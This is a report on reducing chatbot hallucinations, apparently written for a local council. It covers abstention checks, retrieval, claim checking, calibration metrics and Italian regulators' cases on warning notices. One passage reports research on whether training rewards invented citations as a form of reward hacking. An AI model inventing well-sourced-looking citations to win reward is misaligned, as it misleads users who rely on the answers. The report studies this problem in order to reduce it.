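In February 2026 they tried this with four models and a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers a question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise, it says "I don't know". The shares below are derived from the published scores for questions that did not mention scoring.

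| Model | Right: one answer | Right: with check | Wrong: one answer | Wrong: with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check cut Gemini's errors by two-thirds, but a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected it for all four models. When the question stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, the researchers changed the procedure so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. Some of the advantage of stating the rule therefore comes from being able to adapt the procedure to it.

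The models also remained overconfident. They mostly abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than replying "I don't know" to every question. The questions are hard and the models are no longer the newest, so the scores are a poor guide to everyday use today. The researchers acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold.

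### Objections and later tests

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a rebuttal of the preprint, argues that a model never chooses between answering and abstaining because it only computes the next word, so changing the incentives would change the style of its text but not its need to produce text. That is a fair description of how models work, but "I don't know" is also text, and training can make it more or less likely. There is also evidence that models abstain more when they are more likely to be wrong. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B tended to abstain once its confidence fell below about 39%, without being given a threshold. When the researchers stated a threshold, the model followed it only partly.

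In practice, a model can also abstain more often without following the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. With the threshold at 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. Larger models may do better, as the Nature experiment suggests, but a deployer that adds "say if you are unsure" to its instructions can't assume that the assistant will abstain on the right questions.

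It is also unclear whether grading causes hallucination. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked open models 900 questions about law, science and medicine before and after their later training. That training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. The trained models invented many more when asked for citations, as one would expect if training had rewarded answers that looked well sourced. But a more specific pattern that the theory predicted did not appear, and the models may have just been following the instruction to cite something. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven". Whatever the cause, deployers shouldn't tell a model to cite sources unless they also give it some.

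### Curating the training data

Developers can reduce errors by changing a model's training data. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the result about facts that appear only once in training data. In a very simple language model trained on film facts, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50% as the share of such facts rose from 0% to 100%.

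They then trained small neural models on invented biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. Hallucinations fell by about 40% in one of the models, T5-Small. This was surprising because developers normally remove duplicates. The repetition makes a model more confident about the facts it has seen often, and so less likely to produce ones it has barely learned.

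However, the model stopped getting more accurate at direct questions, whereas ordinary training would have kept improving it. It may also bring up the repeated facts too often. The 40% reduction shouldn't be expected in a chatbot, because in two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, early repetition cut hallucinations by only 8–10% and late repetition increased them.

Protecting privacy can conflict with reducing errors. Training with differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any one person's data. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) links this kind of training to more hallucinations, so a developer may have to give up some accuracy to keep personal details out of its model.

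Developers often train a model by having it reason at length before it answers and rewarding it if the final answer is right. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found that this also reinforces false statements in the reasoning. If a model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, corrects itself and answers the question correctly, training rewards the whole text. Across six open models, recall of such falsehoods rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 for falsehoods that training had not rewarded. The models retained falsehoods they had retracted just as well as the others, and became less likely to abstain when asked about them. The researchers measured recall with multiple-choice questions, so the figures don't show how often the falsehoods would appear in ordinary answers.

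The council can't do any of this to a supplier's model. It could pay for fine-tuning, which is extra training on the council's own material, but that may work little better than retrieval. In *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, the average hallucination score fell from 2.3 to 1.3 with fine-tuning, 1.4 with retrieval and 1.2 with both. The differences between the three were not statistically significant. An advantage of retrieval is that staff can correct a document in minutes.

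### Retrieval from chosen sources

How much retrieval helps depends heavily on which documents the service fetches. Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, put 62 questions about cancer to chatbots that used the website of Japan's National Cancer Center, Google results or no documents. Half of the questions were on subjects that the website covered. Doctors checked the answers. The results for GPT-4, by now an old model, were:

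| Documents | Questions answered | Answers with a hallucination | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer centre's website | 22 of 62 | 0 | 0% |
| Google results | 30 of 62 | 8 | 27% |
| None | 62 of 62 | about 25 | about 40% |

The paper reports hallucinations as a share of all questions, which makes the Google version look better than it was. On subjects that the cancer centre's website didn't cover, the paper gives the Google version a hallucination rate of 19%, or 6 of 31 questions. That is lower than the rate with no documents because the Google version declined to answer 15 of the questions. Of the 16 answers it gave, 38% contained a hallucination, about the same as with no documents.

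The version with the cancer centre's website correctly abstained on all 31 questions that the site didn't cover, but it also abstained on 9 of the 31 that the site did cover. Anyone who builds such a service has to pay for writing and updating the documents, and the service will still fail to answer some questions that the documents cover.

Newer models also benefit from retrieval. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, asked five models 50 questions about oral cancer, with and without a 156-page German medical guideline. Their software split the guideline into short passages, searched them by meaning and by keyword, and gave the model the best five with each question. The share of answers with hallucinated content fell from 42% to 4%, according to an automated marker that was not told which answers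 had used the guideline. Accuracy improved most in the weaker models. Three surgeons also marked the answers, but 98.5% of the time they could tell which ones had used the guideline, so their marks are less reliable evidence.

The errors that remain after a model is given reference documents tend to occur where it has to combine them. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, adding information from medicines' package inserts cut the share of prescriptions with a hallucination from 19.7% to 4.7%. It eliminated hallucinations in 33 of the 213 prescriptions and introduced them in one. Eight of the ten remaining errors concerned interactions between drugs, mostly in prescriptions for more than two drugs. A council assistant could make similar errors when a resident asks how a housing benefit affects her council tax, if the two rules are on different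 pages.

Retrieval can also make answers worse. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites a comparison by Rewthamrongsris and colleagues, using questions about antibiotics, in which retrieval lowered the accuracy of two models and left a third's about the same. The council should therefore test its assistant with and without the documents before paying to maintain them.

### Checking each claim against its source

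Retrieval doesn't guarantee that an answer agrees with the documents it cites. Naboulsi cites research by Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17–33% in commercial legal research tools, even though those tools search a database of cases before they answer. In Vollmer and colleagues' test, hallucinations fell to 4%, but scores for whether citations were grounded in the guideline ranged from 51% to 89%. Eastmere's traffic figure was an error of this kind, because the claim was true but the link went to the wrong page.

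A service can look for such mismatches before it shows the answer. Software splits the answer into separate claims, finds the passage cited for each and has a model decide whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The service then removes unsupported claims or has the model rewrite them.

Like a human marker, a checker raises false alarms, and they add up because most claims are sound. Suppose the council's 10,000 daily answers contain 100,000 claims and their sources fail to support 2% of them. A checker that catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of the others would produce:

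- 1,600 unsupported claims caught
- 400 unsupported claims missed
- 4,900 supported claims wrongly flagged

If the service deleted every flagged claim, residents would lose three sound claims for every bad one removed. The council could have a slower, more expensive model recheck only the 6,500 flagged claims. This would keep many of the sound ones but would not catch the 400 bad claims that the checker missed.

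Naboulsi had a similar problem when using a model with web search to check whether citations existed. When the search worked poorly, the model failed to confirm real publications and counted too many citations as invented. The council can avoid this by saving the passages the assistant used, so the checker doesn't have to find them again.

Even a perfect checker would pass an answer that gave last year's tax threshold if the council's page still listed it, and it wouldn't detect that an answer had left out Friday's deadline.

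### A second pass by another model

A second model can also judge the answer as a whole, without any documents. The agreement check in the Nature experiment is a simple version in which the same model both answers and judges. It needs three runs for each question instead of one, so it roughly triples the cost and makes users wait longer. It also misses any error that the model repeats. After the check, Gemini 3 Pro still gave wrong answers that it had judged consistent to 9% of the questions.

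A separately trained checker can learn to recognise some of a model's wrong answers. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B, an open model, answer trivia questions. They compared releasing answers based on the model's own estimate that it was right with using a checker, a version of the model trained on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. The checker released answers to 30.9% of questions, compared with 20.2% using the model's own estimate, and 14.5% of the released answers were wrong, compared with 23.0%.

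The checker let through more answers, with fewer errors per answer, which shows that a provider doesn't always have to give fewer answers to reduce errors. But it still withheld more than two-thirds of them. On a second set of questions, similar to what people type into a search engine, it beat the model's own estimate but scored worse than answering nothing would have. This suggests that a checker trained on one kind of question may not work on another.

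### Fewer false answers and fewer useful ones

Once a provider has improved the documents and the checks as far as it can, abstaining more will mean losing some correct answers. In the Japanese test, GPT-4 gave about 37 answers free of hallucinations without documents and 22 with the cancer centre's website. The website version therefore lost about 15 acceptable answers and avoided about 25 bad ones. It is better overall if a bad answer does more than 0.6 times as much harm as an acceptable one does good. That is clearly true for questions about cancer, but less clear for trivia questions.

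When a model declines to answer, how much the user loses depends on what the reply offers instead. One test question was which hospital in a district of Sapporo would be best for a friend with bile duct cancer. GPT-4 without documents listed hospitals, one of which does not exist. With the cancer centre's website, it replied that the text didn't include this information. GPT-3.5, an older model using the same website, also suggested a cancer support centre whose staff could help find a hospital. That reply was the most useful of the three, although a test would count it as an abstention. The council's assistant should likewise give the benefits office's number when it declines a question about benefits.

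### Choosing the threshold

To choose a threshold, the council can ask how many correct answers it would give up to avoid one wrong answer. If that number is L, the threshold is L ÷ (1 + L). L might be 1 for library opening hours, which gives a threshold of 50%, and 9 for benefit deadlines, which gives 90%. L should be higher if staff can answer the question within minutes, because declining then inconveniences the resident little, and lower if she has no other way to get an answer.

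Then the council tries out several thresholds on questions that it has already marked. This requires a well-calibrated confidence score for each answer. Suppose the assistant's 1,000 marked answers, 30 of them wrong, gave these results (the figures are invented):

| Answer only above | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if an error costs 3 | Score if an error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 970 | 30 | 0 | 880 | 700 |
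| 50% | 963 | 17 | 20 | 912 | 810 |
| 75% | 947 | 8 | 45 | 923 | 875 |
| 90% | 917 | 3 | 80 | 908 | 890 |

With a penalty of 3, the best threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%, as the formula predicts. If the best threshold in such a table is far from the one the formula gives, the confidence scores are probably wrong.

The table also shows how much work the council would create for staff. At 10,000 questions a day, a 90% threshold would prevent 270 wrong answers but send 800 questions to staff, including 530 that the assistant would have answered correctly. If the benefits office can take only 300 extra calls, the council could use the 90% threshold for benefits, housing and debt and a lower one for everything else.

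Software outside the model should apply the threshold, because a model may ignore one in its instructions. Raising the threshold will then never produce more answers, but the answers may still be poor. When Moon set up such a filter using one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another, the filter did worse at a threshold of 75% than abstaining from every question. The council should therefore set up its filter using its own residents' questions. It may not need very many. In one of Moon's tests, at the same threshold, 100 marked questions were too few to beat constant abstention, but 200 were enough.

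Changing the assistant's instructions can also stop it from abstaining, even if the change seems to affect only style. Moon trained one model to abstain when its confidence was below a stated threshold. With the threshold at 75%, the model answered only 1% of questions, but it answered more than 90% after Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to its instructions.

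## Producing confidence scores that match how often answers are right

The council can use a confidence threshold only if its assistant's confidence scores are reliable. Users could also use reliable scores to decide which answers to check. The ICO suggested in 2024 that services offer confidence scores to show how reliable an output is, but it didn't say how to calculate them. A language model has no built-in figure for how likely its answer is to be true, so the provider has to derive a score from something else and test it against answers that have been marked right or wrong.

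### Calibration error and discrimination

Suppose a service labels 1,000 answers with its confidence, and people then mark them.

| Confidence label | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap × share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.03 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0 × 0.1 = 0 |

The total of the last column, 0.06, is the expected calibration error (ECE). On average, the labels are off by six percentage points:

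ECE = sum over all groups of (group's share of answers × |average confidence − share right|)

If the scores take many different values, the tester first has to sort them into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, note that the result depends on the choice of bins. Wide bins can hide errors, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out.

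If the service instead labels every answer 80%, the ECE is zero, because 800 of the 1,000 answers are right. The labels are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

A second measure, discrimination, shows whether right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. The usual statistic is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The 800 right and 200 wrong answers make 160,000 pairs. With the original labels, the right answer scores higher in 86,100 pairs and ties in 53,800, so the AUROC is (86,100 + 26,900) ÷ 160,000, or 0.71. If every label is 80%, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

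Poor calibration is much easier to fix than poor discrimination. Once the provider knows that answers labelled 95% are right 90% of the time, and those labelled 80% are right 70% of the time, it can change the labels to match. The ECE on this set then falls to zero, but the AUROC stays at 0.71, because relabelling can't separate the 60 wrong answers in the top group from the 540 right ones. A provider choosing between methods should therefore look at discrimination first.

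The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The original labels score 0.147, labelling every answer 80% scores 0.160, and the corrected labels score 0.142.

### Five sources for a score

| Method | Access it needs | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | The probability of each generated word | Almost none |
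| Stated confidence | The model's text | A few more words |
| Agreement between samples | The model's text | About ten more answers, and comparisons between them |
| Internal signals | The numbers inside the model, or inside a second model that reads the answer | Little, after costly preparation |
| Removing doubtful claims | The model's text and a set of marked answers | Several more runs to split, score and rewrite the answer |

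### Probabilities of the generated words

Some suppliers return the answer along with the probability of each generated word. The product of these probabilities is a poor confidence score because it falls as the answer gets longer. If every word has a probability of 95%, a five-word answer scores 77% and a twenty-word answer scores 36%. A common alternative, which *BaseCal* (2026) uses as a baseline, is to average the probabilities.

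Averaging the probabilities of the words in an answer can hide a low probability for the one word that matters. For example, if a model writes "The bridge opened in 1931" with a probability of 0.99 for each of the first four words and 0.30 for the year, the average is 85%, even though the model would write something other than 1931 seven times out of ten.

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) warns that these probabilities may not be reliable estimates of correctness after the training that turns a model into a chatbot. In tests of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, Tian and colleagues found in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that asking a model how confident it was, instead of using these probabilities, often halved the calibration error.

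### Asking the model for its confidence

The provider can add an instruction such as "give the probability, from 0 to 100, that your answer is correct". This works with any chatbot. But the model generates the number the same way as the rest of its text, so the number won't necessarily match how often its answers are right.

The best recent models can estimate well how likely their answers are to be right. In July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues published a test of 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some questions needed careful calculation, and others were practically impossible to answer without a lucky guess, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and gave 25% confidence would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about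 the same as a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, who scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser would. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its confidence scores were either close to 25% or above 80%.

The two best models did far worse on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of very hard questions. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 34% right with a calibration error of 46 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 46% right with an error of 50 points. Scale AI, which publishes these results, calculates the error from the models' stated confidence and gives large gaps more weight. A model that claimed 80% confidence every time and got 34% right would have an error of 46 points. Errors in the test may explain some of the gap, since a 2025 investigation suggested that the answer key could be wrong for about 30% of the text-only chemistry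 and biology questions.

Newer models have replaced both of these, but the contrast still shows that a model can be well calibrated on one set of questions and badly overconfident on a harder one. The council therefore can't rely on a calibration figure from somebody else's test.

Small models are a poor choice for this method. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3–9 billion parameters gave close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Their word probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than their stated confidence did.

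The wording of the request also affects confidence scores, although *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that larger models' scores varied less when the wording changed. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), better prompts alone don't consistently fix overconfidence, but combining stated confidence with several sampled answers can help. The council should test the exact wording it plans to use and then keep it unchanged.

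### Comparing the meaning of several answers

If a model is guessing, it will often guess differently the next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a score. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question about ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "1913" and "It opened in 1913" count as one. A language model makes these comparisons.
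3. Calculate how spread out the answers are across the groups. If P is the share of answers in a group, then:

semantic entropy = −(sum over all groups of P × ln P)

Suppose seven of ten answers give 1913 as the year the bridge opened, two give 1931 and one gives 1923. The semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.80. It would be zero if all ten agreed and 2.30 if they all differed.

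*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) converts entropy into a confidence score with the formula e^(−entropy), which gives 45% here, although 70% of the samples were 1913. The formula only puts entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, so 45% isn't the chance that 1913 is correct. The provider still has to compare the scores with answers marked right or wrong and adjust the scores to match.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a similar measure that ignored meaning. The models tested are now old. The version that counts answers worked about as well as the one that uses probabilities, and it doesn't need access to them. But for the council, generating ten extra answers to each of 10,000 daily questions would mean 100,000 more answers a day.

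Grouping answers can go wrong, as when the software treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service launched, and so flagged a correct answer. It would also report high uncertainty if a resident asked for a nice local walk and the model suggested ten different ones, even if all ten were good suggestions.

A more serious problem is an error that the model repeats every time. If all ten answers are 1931, the semantic entropy is zero and the confidence score is at its maximum. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch arbitrary errors and say that it doesn't help with consistent ones. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that a small Llama model gave identical output in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations.

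Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested these errors separately. They called an error consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 when the wrong answers varied, but only 0.36–0.54, about chance or worse, when they were consistent. Larger models made far fewer of the varying errors but about as many of the consistent ones. As models improve, semantic entropy may therefore miss a larger share of their remaining errors.

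A second model can help detect errors, because different models often make different mistakes. The larger Llama3.1-70B consistently made only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B repeated. The council could ask two models from different developers and lower the confidence score if they disagree.

This kind of method may also work poorly for assistants that answer from documents. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that methods judging only a model's output did little better than chance on RAGTruth, a benchmark of such answers. Perhaps a model that misreads a passage once tends to misread it the same way again.

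### Reading a signal inside the model

As a model generates each word, its layers produce long lists of numbers called hidden states. These can contain a signal that the model is about to state something false. A probe is a small program that looks for that signal. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained such probes in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025). They had several open models write long answers full of facts, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label the names, dates and citations as supported or not. The researchers adjusted each probe's weights until its scores matched the labels as closely as possible. They used about 25,000 answers to train probes for their two main models. In a check with planted errors, the labelling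 process caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. A version of the probe that also slightly modified the model reached 0.90. The simple probe takes almost no extra compute because it uses hidden states the model already computes.

Even so, the best probes caught only about 70% of invented items when set to flag 10% of the sound ones, which Obeso and colleagues consider too unreliable for practical use. If 2% of the items in the council's answers were invented, out of 1,000 items the probe would catch 14 of the 20 invented ones and wrongly flag 98 of the 980 sound ones, so seven out of eight flags would be false alarms.

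The probe also mainly targets invented names, dates and citations. If the assistant credits Eastmere's bridge to a real engineer who built a different one, there is no invented name to detect. Repeated errors are harder for probes to detect as well. When Tan and colleagues trained probes on one set of questions and tested them on another, the AUROC for repeated errors was 0.69–0.79. Adding a probe on a second model raised it to 0.79–0.88.

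Customers can't see a closed model's hidden states, so *Grounding Probes* (2026) runs the answer through a separate open model and probes that model instead. The results were weaker where errors were rare. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.76 overall but only about 0.40 for two models that hallucinated in roughly 10% of answers. Its calibration error reached 0.12 on one type of task. The council's assistant makes even fewer errors, so the council would need to test such a probe on the assistant's answers before relying on it.

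### Removing claims until an error rate is met

The other methods give a score and leave the provider to decide what to do with it. Conformal filtering starts from an error rate that the provider chooses, such as 10%, and removes doubtful claims until the answers meet it. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced it:

1. Software splits each answer into claims and scores each claim, for example by counting how many of five other answers to the same question also contain it.
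2. People mark the claims in n sample answers as true or false.
3. For each sample answer, software finds the lowest cut-off that would remove every false claim.
4. It sorts these cut-offs from lowest to highest and chooses the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the chosen error rate.
5. When the service is running, it removes every claim that scores below the chosen cut-off and joins up the rest.

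Suppose the council marks 99 answers and chooses an error rate of 10%, so it uses the 90th-lowest cut-off. If a resident's question comes from the same mix as the 99, the cut-off its answer needs is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the order. There is then at least a 90% chance that it is no higher than the 90th, in which case every remaining claim is true. This chance is still at least 90% if the scores are poor, but the filter then has to delete more true claims.

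Mohri and Hashimoto graded 50 of GPT-4's answers by hand for each of three sets of questions. On short biographies, the filter raised the share of answers with no false claims from about 25% to about 80% and removed about half the claims. On questions that people typed into Google, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed about a quarter of the claims.

High targets can leave very little of an answer. With n marked answers, the method can't guarantee an error rate below 1 ÷ (n + 1), so it would need at least 1,999 marked answers to meet the council's limit of 0.05% for serious errors. With exactly 1,999, it would use the strictest cut-off that any of those answers needed.

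Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that high targets often produced empty answers. An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success under the guarantee. A provider that advertises this kind of guarantee should publish how many answers are empty and how many still answer the question. Chen and colleagues also found that small models that check whether a document supports a claim scored claims at least as well as large language models did, with a fraction of the computing.

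Deleting claims can also break an explanation. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that judging each claim independently suits biographies but fails where later statements depend on earlier ones. If the filter removes the income limit from an answer about council tax, "so you qualify" may remain unsupported. Another option is to make a doubtful claim vaguer. "The bridge opened in 1913" could become "the bridge opened in the early twentieth century", and *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) cites research in which such rewriting worked better than deletion.

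The guarantee also holds on average over possible samples of marked answers, not for each sample. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 answers in half, set the cut-off on one half, and tested it on the other. The share of fully correct answers varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. The council would need a larger sample to be confident that its own cut-off worked.

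### Scores for single claims

A single score gives little information about a long answer. If the resident saw a label of 60%, she would know that something might be wrong but not whether to check the deadline or the office's opening hours.

Methods for short answers need adapting to score individual claims. A model that writes a biography twice may start with the person's family once and their career the next time, but this difference doesn't indicate whether either account is true. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used software to split each biography into claims and write questions that each claim would answer. The model answered every question three times, and the software measured how well those answers agreed with each other and with the original claim. Ten claims with two questions each would require 60 extra answers.

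Scoring each word takes less computation, but it may highlight uncertainty about phrasing when the fact itself is not in doubt. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) based word scores on each word's probability and asked the model to score its reasoning steps and its whole answer. More detailed scores did not reliably make users' own answers more accurate.

A provider can't multiply the claim scores to get a score for the whole answer, because errors often occur together. If the assistant has confused two benefits, all ten claims may be wrong. Claim scores also miss omissions, such as Friday's deadline. The council therefore needs to calibrate claim scores against marked claims and whole-answer scores against marked answers.

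### New topics, languages and model versions

A score that is well calibrated overall can still be wrong for every subject. Suppose the assistant gives 500 answers about libraries and 500 about housing, all with 80% confidence. If 95% of the library answers and 65% of the housing answers are right, overall accuracy is 80% and the ECE is zero. But the score is 15 points too low for libraries and 15 points too high for housing, where mistakes do more harm. The council should measure calibration separately for each important subject and for each language that residents use.

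Training a model to give better confidence scores may not help much on new subjects. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer multiple-choice questions correctly. On questions like those in the training data, the models' confidence matched their accuracy. On other subjects, it mostly reflected how consistently the model answered. A trained score can therefore share semantic entropy's weakness of giving high confidence to repeated errors.

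Conformal filtering also depends on a close match between the marked answers and the ones it filters. When Chen and colleagues set the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4 and then filtered other models' answers, the share of answers with no false claims could fall below the target, particularly on mathematics. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), a guarantee calibrated without pressure on the models to conform failed when they were under that pressure. Calibrating under the same pressure restored the guaranteed 90% coverage and cut the rate of acting on wrong answers from 12.1% to 2.6%. The council's test set should likewise include conversations in which residents insist on something false.

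The council also cannot assume that a newer model or a different setting will be as well calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was worse calibrated than Google's previous generation. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low reasoning effort and 0.117 at the standard setting.

The council should therefore recheck calibration before every change of model, settings, instructions or scoring method, and after any major change to its documents, including the new tax rates each April. It should also check regularly, because the questions change and the supplier may update the model without notice. Monthly checks would be reasonable for benefits and housing, and quarterly checks for subjects where errors do little harm.

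Each check needs enough answers with the same label. If 45 of 50 answers labelled 95% are right, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of right answers runs from 79% to 96%, so the label could still be accurate. If 180 of 200 are right, the interval runs from 85% to 93%, which excludes 95%, and the council should change the label to 90%. The assistant shouldn't show percentages for subjects with too few marked answers for such a check.

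## Wording and placing general warnings

Even if the council withheld every answer with a confidence below 90%, about 30 wrong answers a day would still reach residents. Most providers deal with the remaining errors by adding a general warning, an easy-to-add notice about the whole service such as "AI can make mistakes". Italy's competition authority went into unusual detail about how to word and place these warnings in three cases it closed between December 2025 and April 2026.

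### The Italian argument for a warning

The cases concerned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer; Mistral, the French developer of the chatbot Le Chat; and NOVA AI, a Turkish service that gives users access to other companies' models. The authority suspected all three of breaking the Consumer Code, Italy's consumer-protection law, by not telling users clearly enough that answers might be false.

Italy's communications regulator quoted the argument from the notice that opened the DeepSeek case, in AGCOM's *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025). It has four steps:

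1. Choosing one chatbot over its competitors is a "commercial decision" under the Consumer Code.
2. To make that decision knowingly, people need to know that the chatbot may give them inaccurate, misleading or invented information.
3. Without that information, they choose in the mistaken belief that they can rely on the answers completely.
4. The mistake then affects what they do with the answers, including decisions about health, money and the law.

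AGCOM's *Delibera n. 80/26/CONS* (2026) records that, in the NOVA AI case, the authority added that choosing a service is a commercial decision even if the service is free. *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*, a note by the law firm BDK Advokati, points out that the EU's AI Act would not have required DeepSeek or NOVA AI to tell users about hallucinations.

The argument supports more than a warning. If every chatbot carries the same notice, it can't help people choose between them. For that, they would need error rates measured in the same way for each service, which the authority didn't ask for. A warning is more useful to someone deciding whether to use a chatbot at all, or for which questions.

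The two Italian regulators also disagreed about who was in charge. The communications regulator refused to give an opinion in any of the three cases because it considers these chatbots a kind of search engine, and therefore its own responsibility under the EU's Digital Services Act. The competition authority replied that web search is only an optional feature of the chatbots, and that consumer law applies anyway. The communications regulator reserved the right to act separately, so a provider that satisfies one regulator may still face action from the other.

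### Faults in the earlier notices

DeepSeek's chat window carried the notice "AI-generated, for reference only". The competition authority thought this too generic to tell an average consumer that an answer might be invented. The notice also appeared in English even when the user wrote in Italian and got an Italian answer. DeepSeek acknowledged in its terms of use that outputs "may contain errors or omissions", but the terms were also in English, and users had to scroll to the bottom of the homepage to find the link. The homepage, sign-up page and log-in page had no warning.

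Le Chat had no warning in the chat window. According to the opening notice quoted in AGCOM's *Delibera n. 307/25/CONS* (2025), desktop users had to go through four screens to reach a help-centre page that mentioned occasional wrong answers. The page seemed to exist only in English and French, and app users couldn't reach it that way. NOVA AI had no warning anywhere, even in its terms, although the companies whose models it used did warn their own users.

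Mistral replied that everyone knows AI systems can hallucinate, and that Le Chat's answers generally suggest checking where necessary. The authority did not rule on this defence because Mistral offered to change its notices.

Mistral's first point has some support. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025, shortly before the Mistral case opened. 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. But 20% thought it rarely or never did, and they are the people who most need a warning. Italians may also have answered differently. And someone can know that chatbots make mistakes without knowing how often a particular one does, or which of its answers to check.

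### What the three companies promised

The competition authority, AGCM, accepted commitments first from DeepSeek (AGCM, 2025) and then from Mistral (AGCM, 2026). The trade publication PPC Land (2026) describes the authority's later agreement with NOVA AI. The notices below are translated from Italian.

| | DeepSeek | Mistral (Le Chat) | NOVA AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case opened | 2 April 2025 | 3 June 2025 | 30 May 2025 |
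| Commitments accepted | 16 December 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 21 April 2026 |
| Permanent notice in the chat | "AI-generated content. Always check the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies" | Web: "Le Chat can make mistakes. Check the answers. Learn more". App: "Possible errors in answers. Learn more" | "AI answers may not be accurate. Be sure to check the information is correct" |
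| Before sign-up | A similar notice, placed before the "Register" button | Links to the terms | The same notice |
| Time to make the changes | 90 days | Four months to translate the website; the rest was already in place | 60 days |
| Time to report to the authority | 120 days | 120 days | 90 days |

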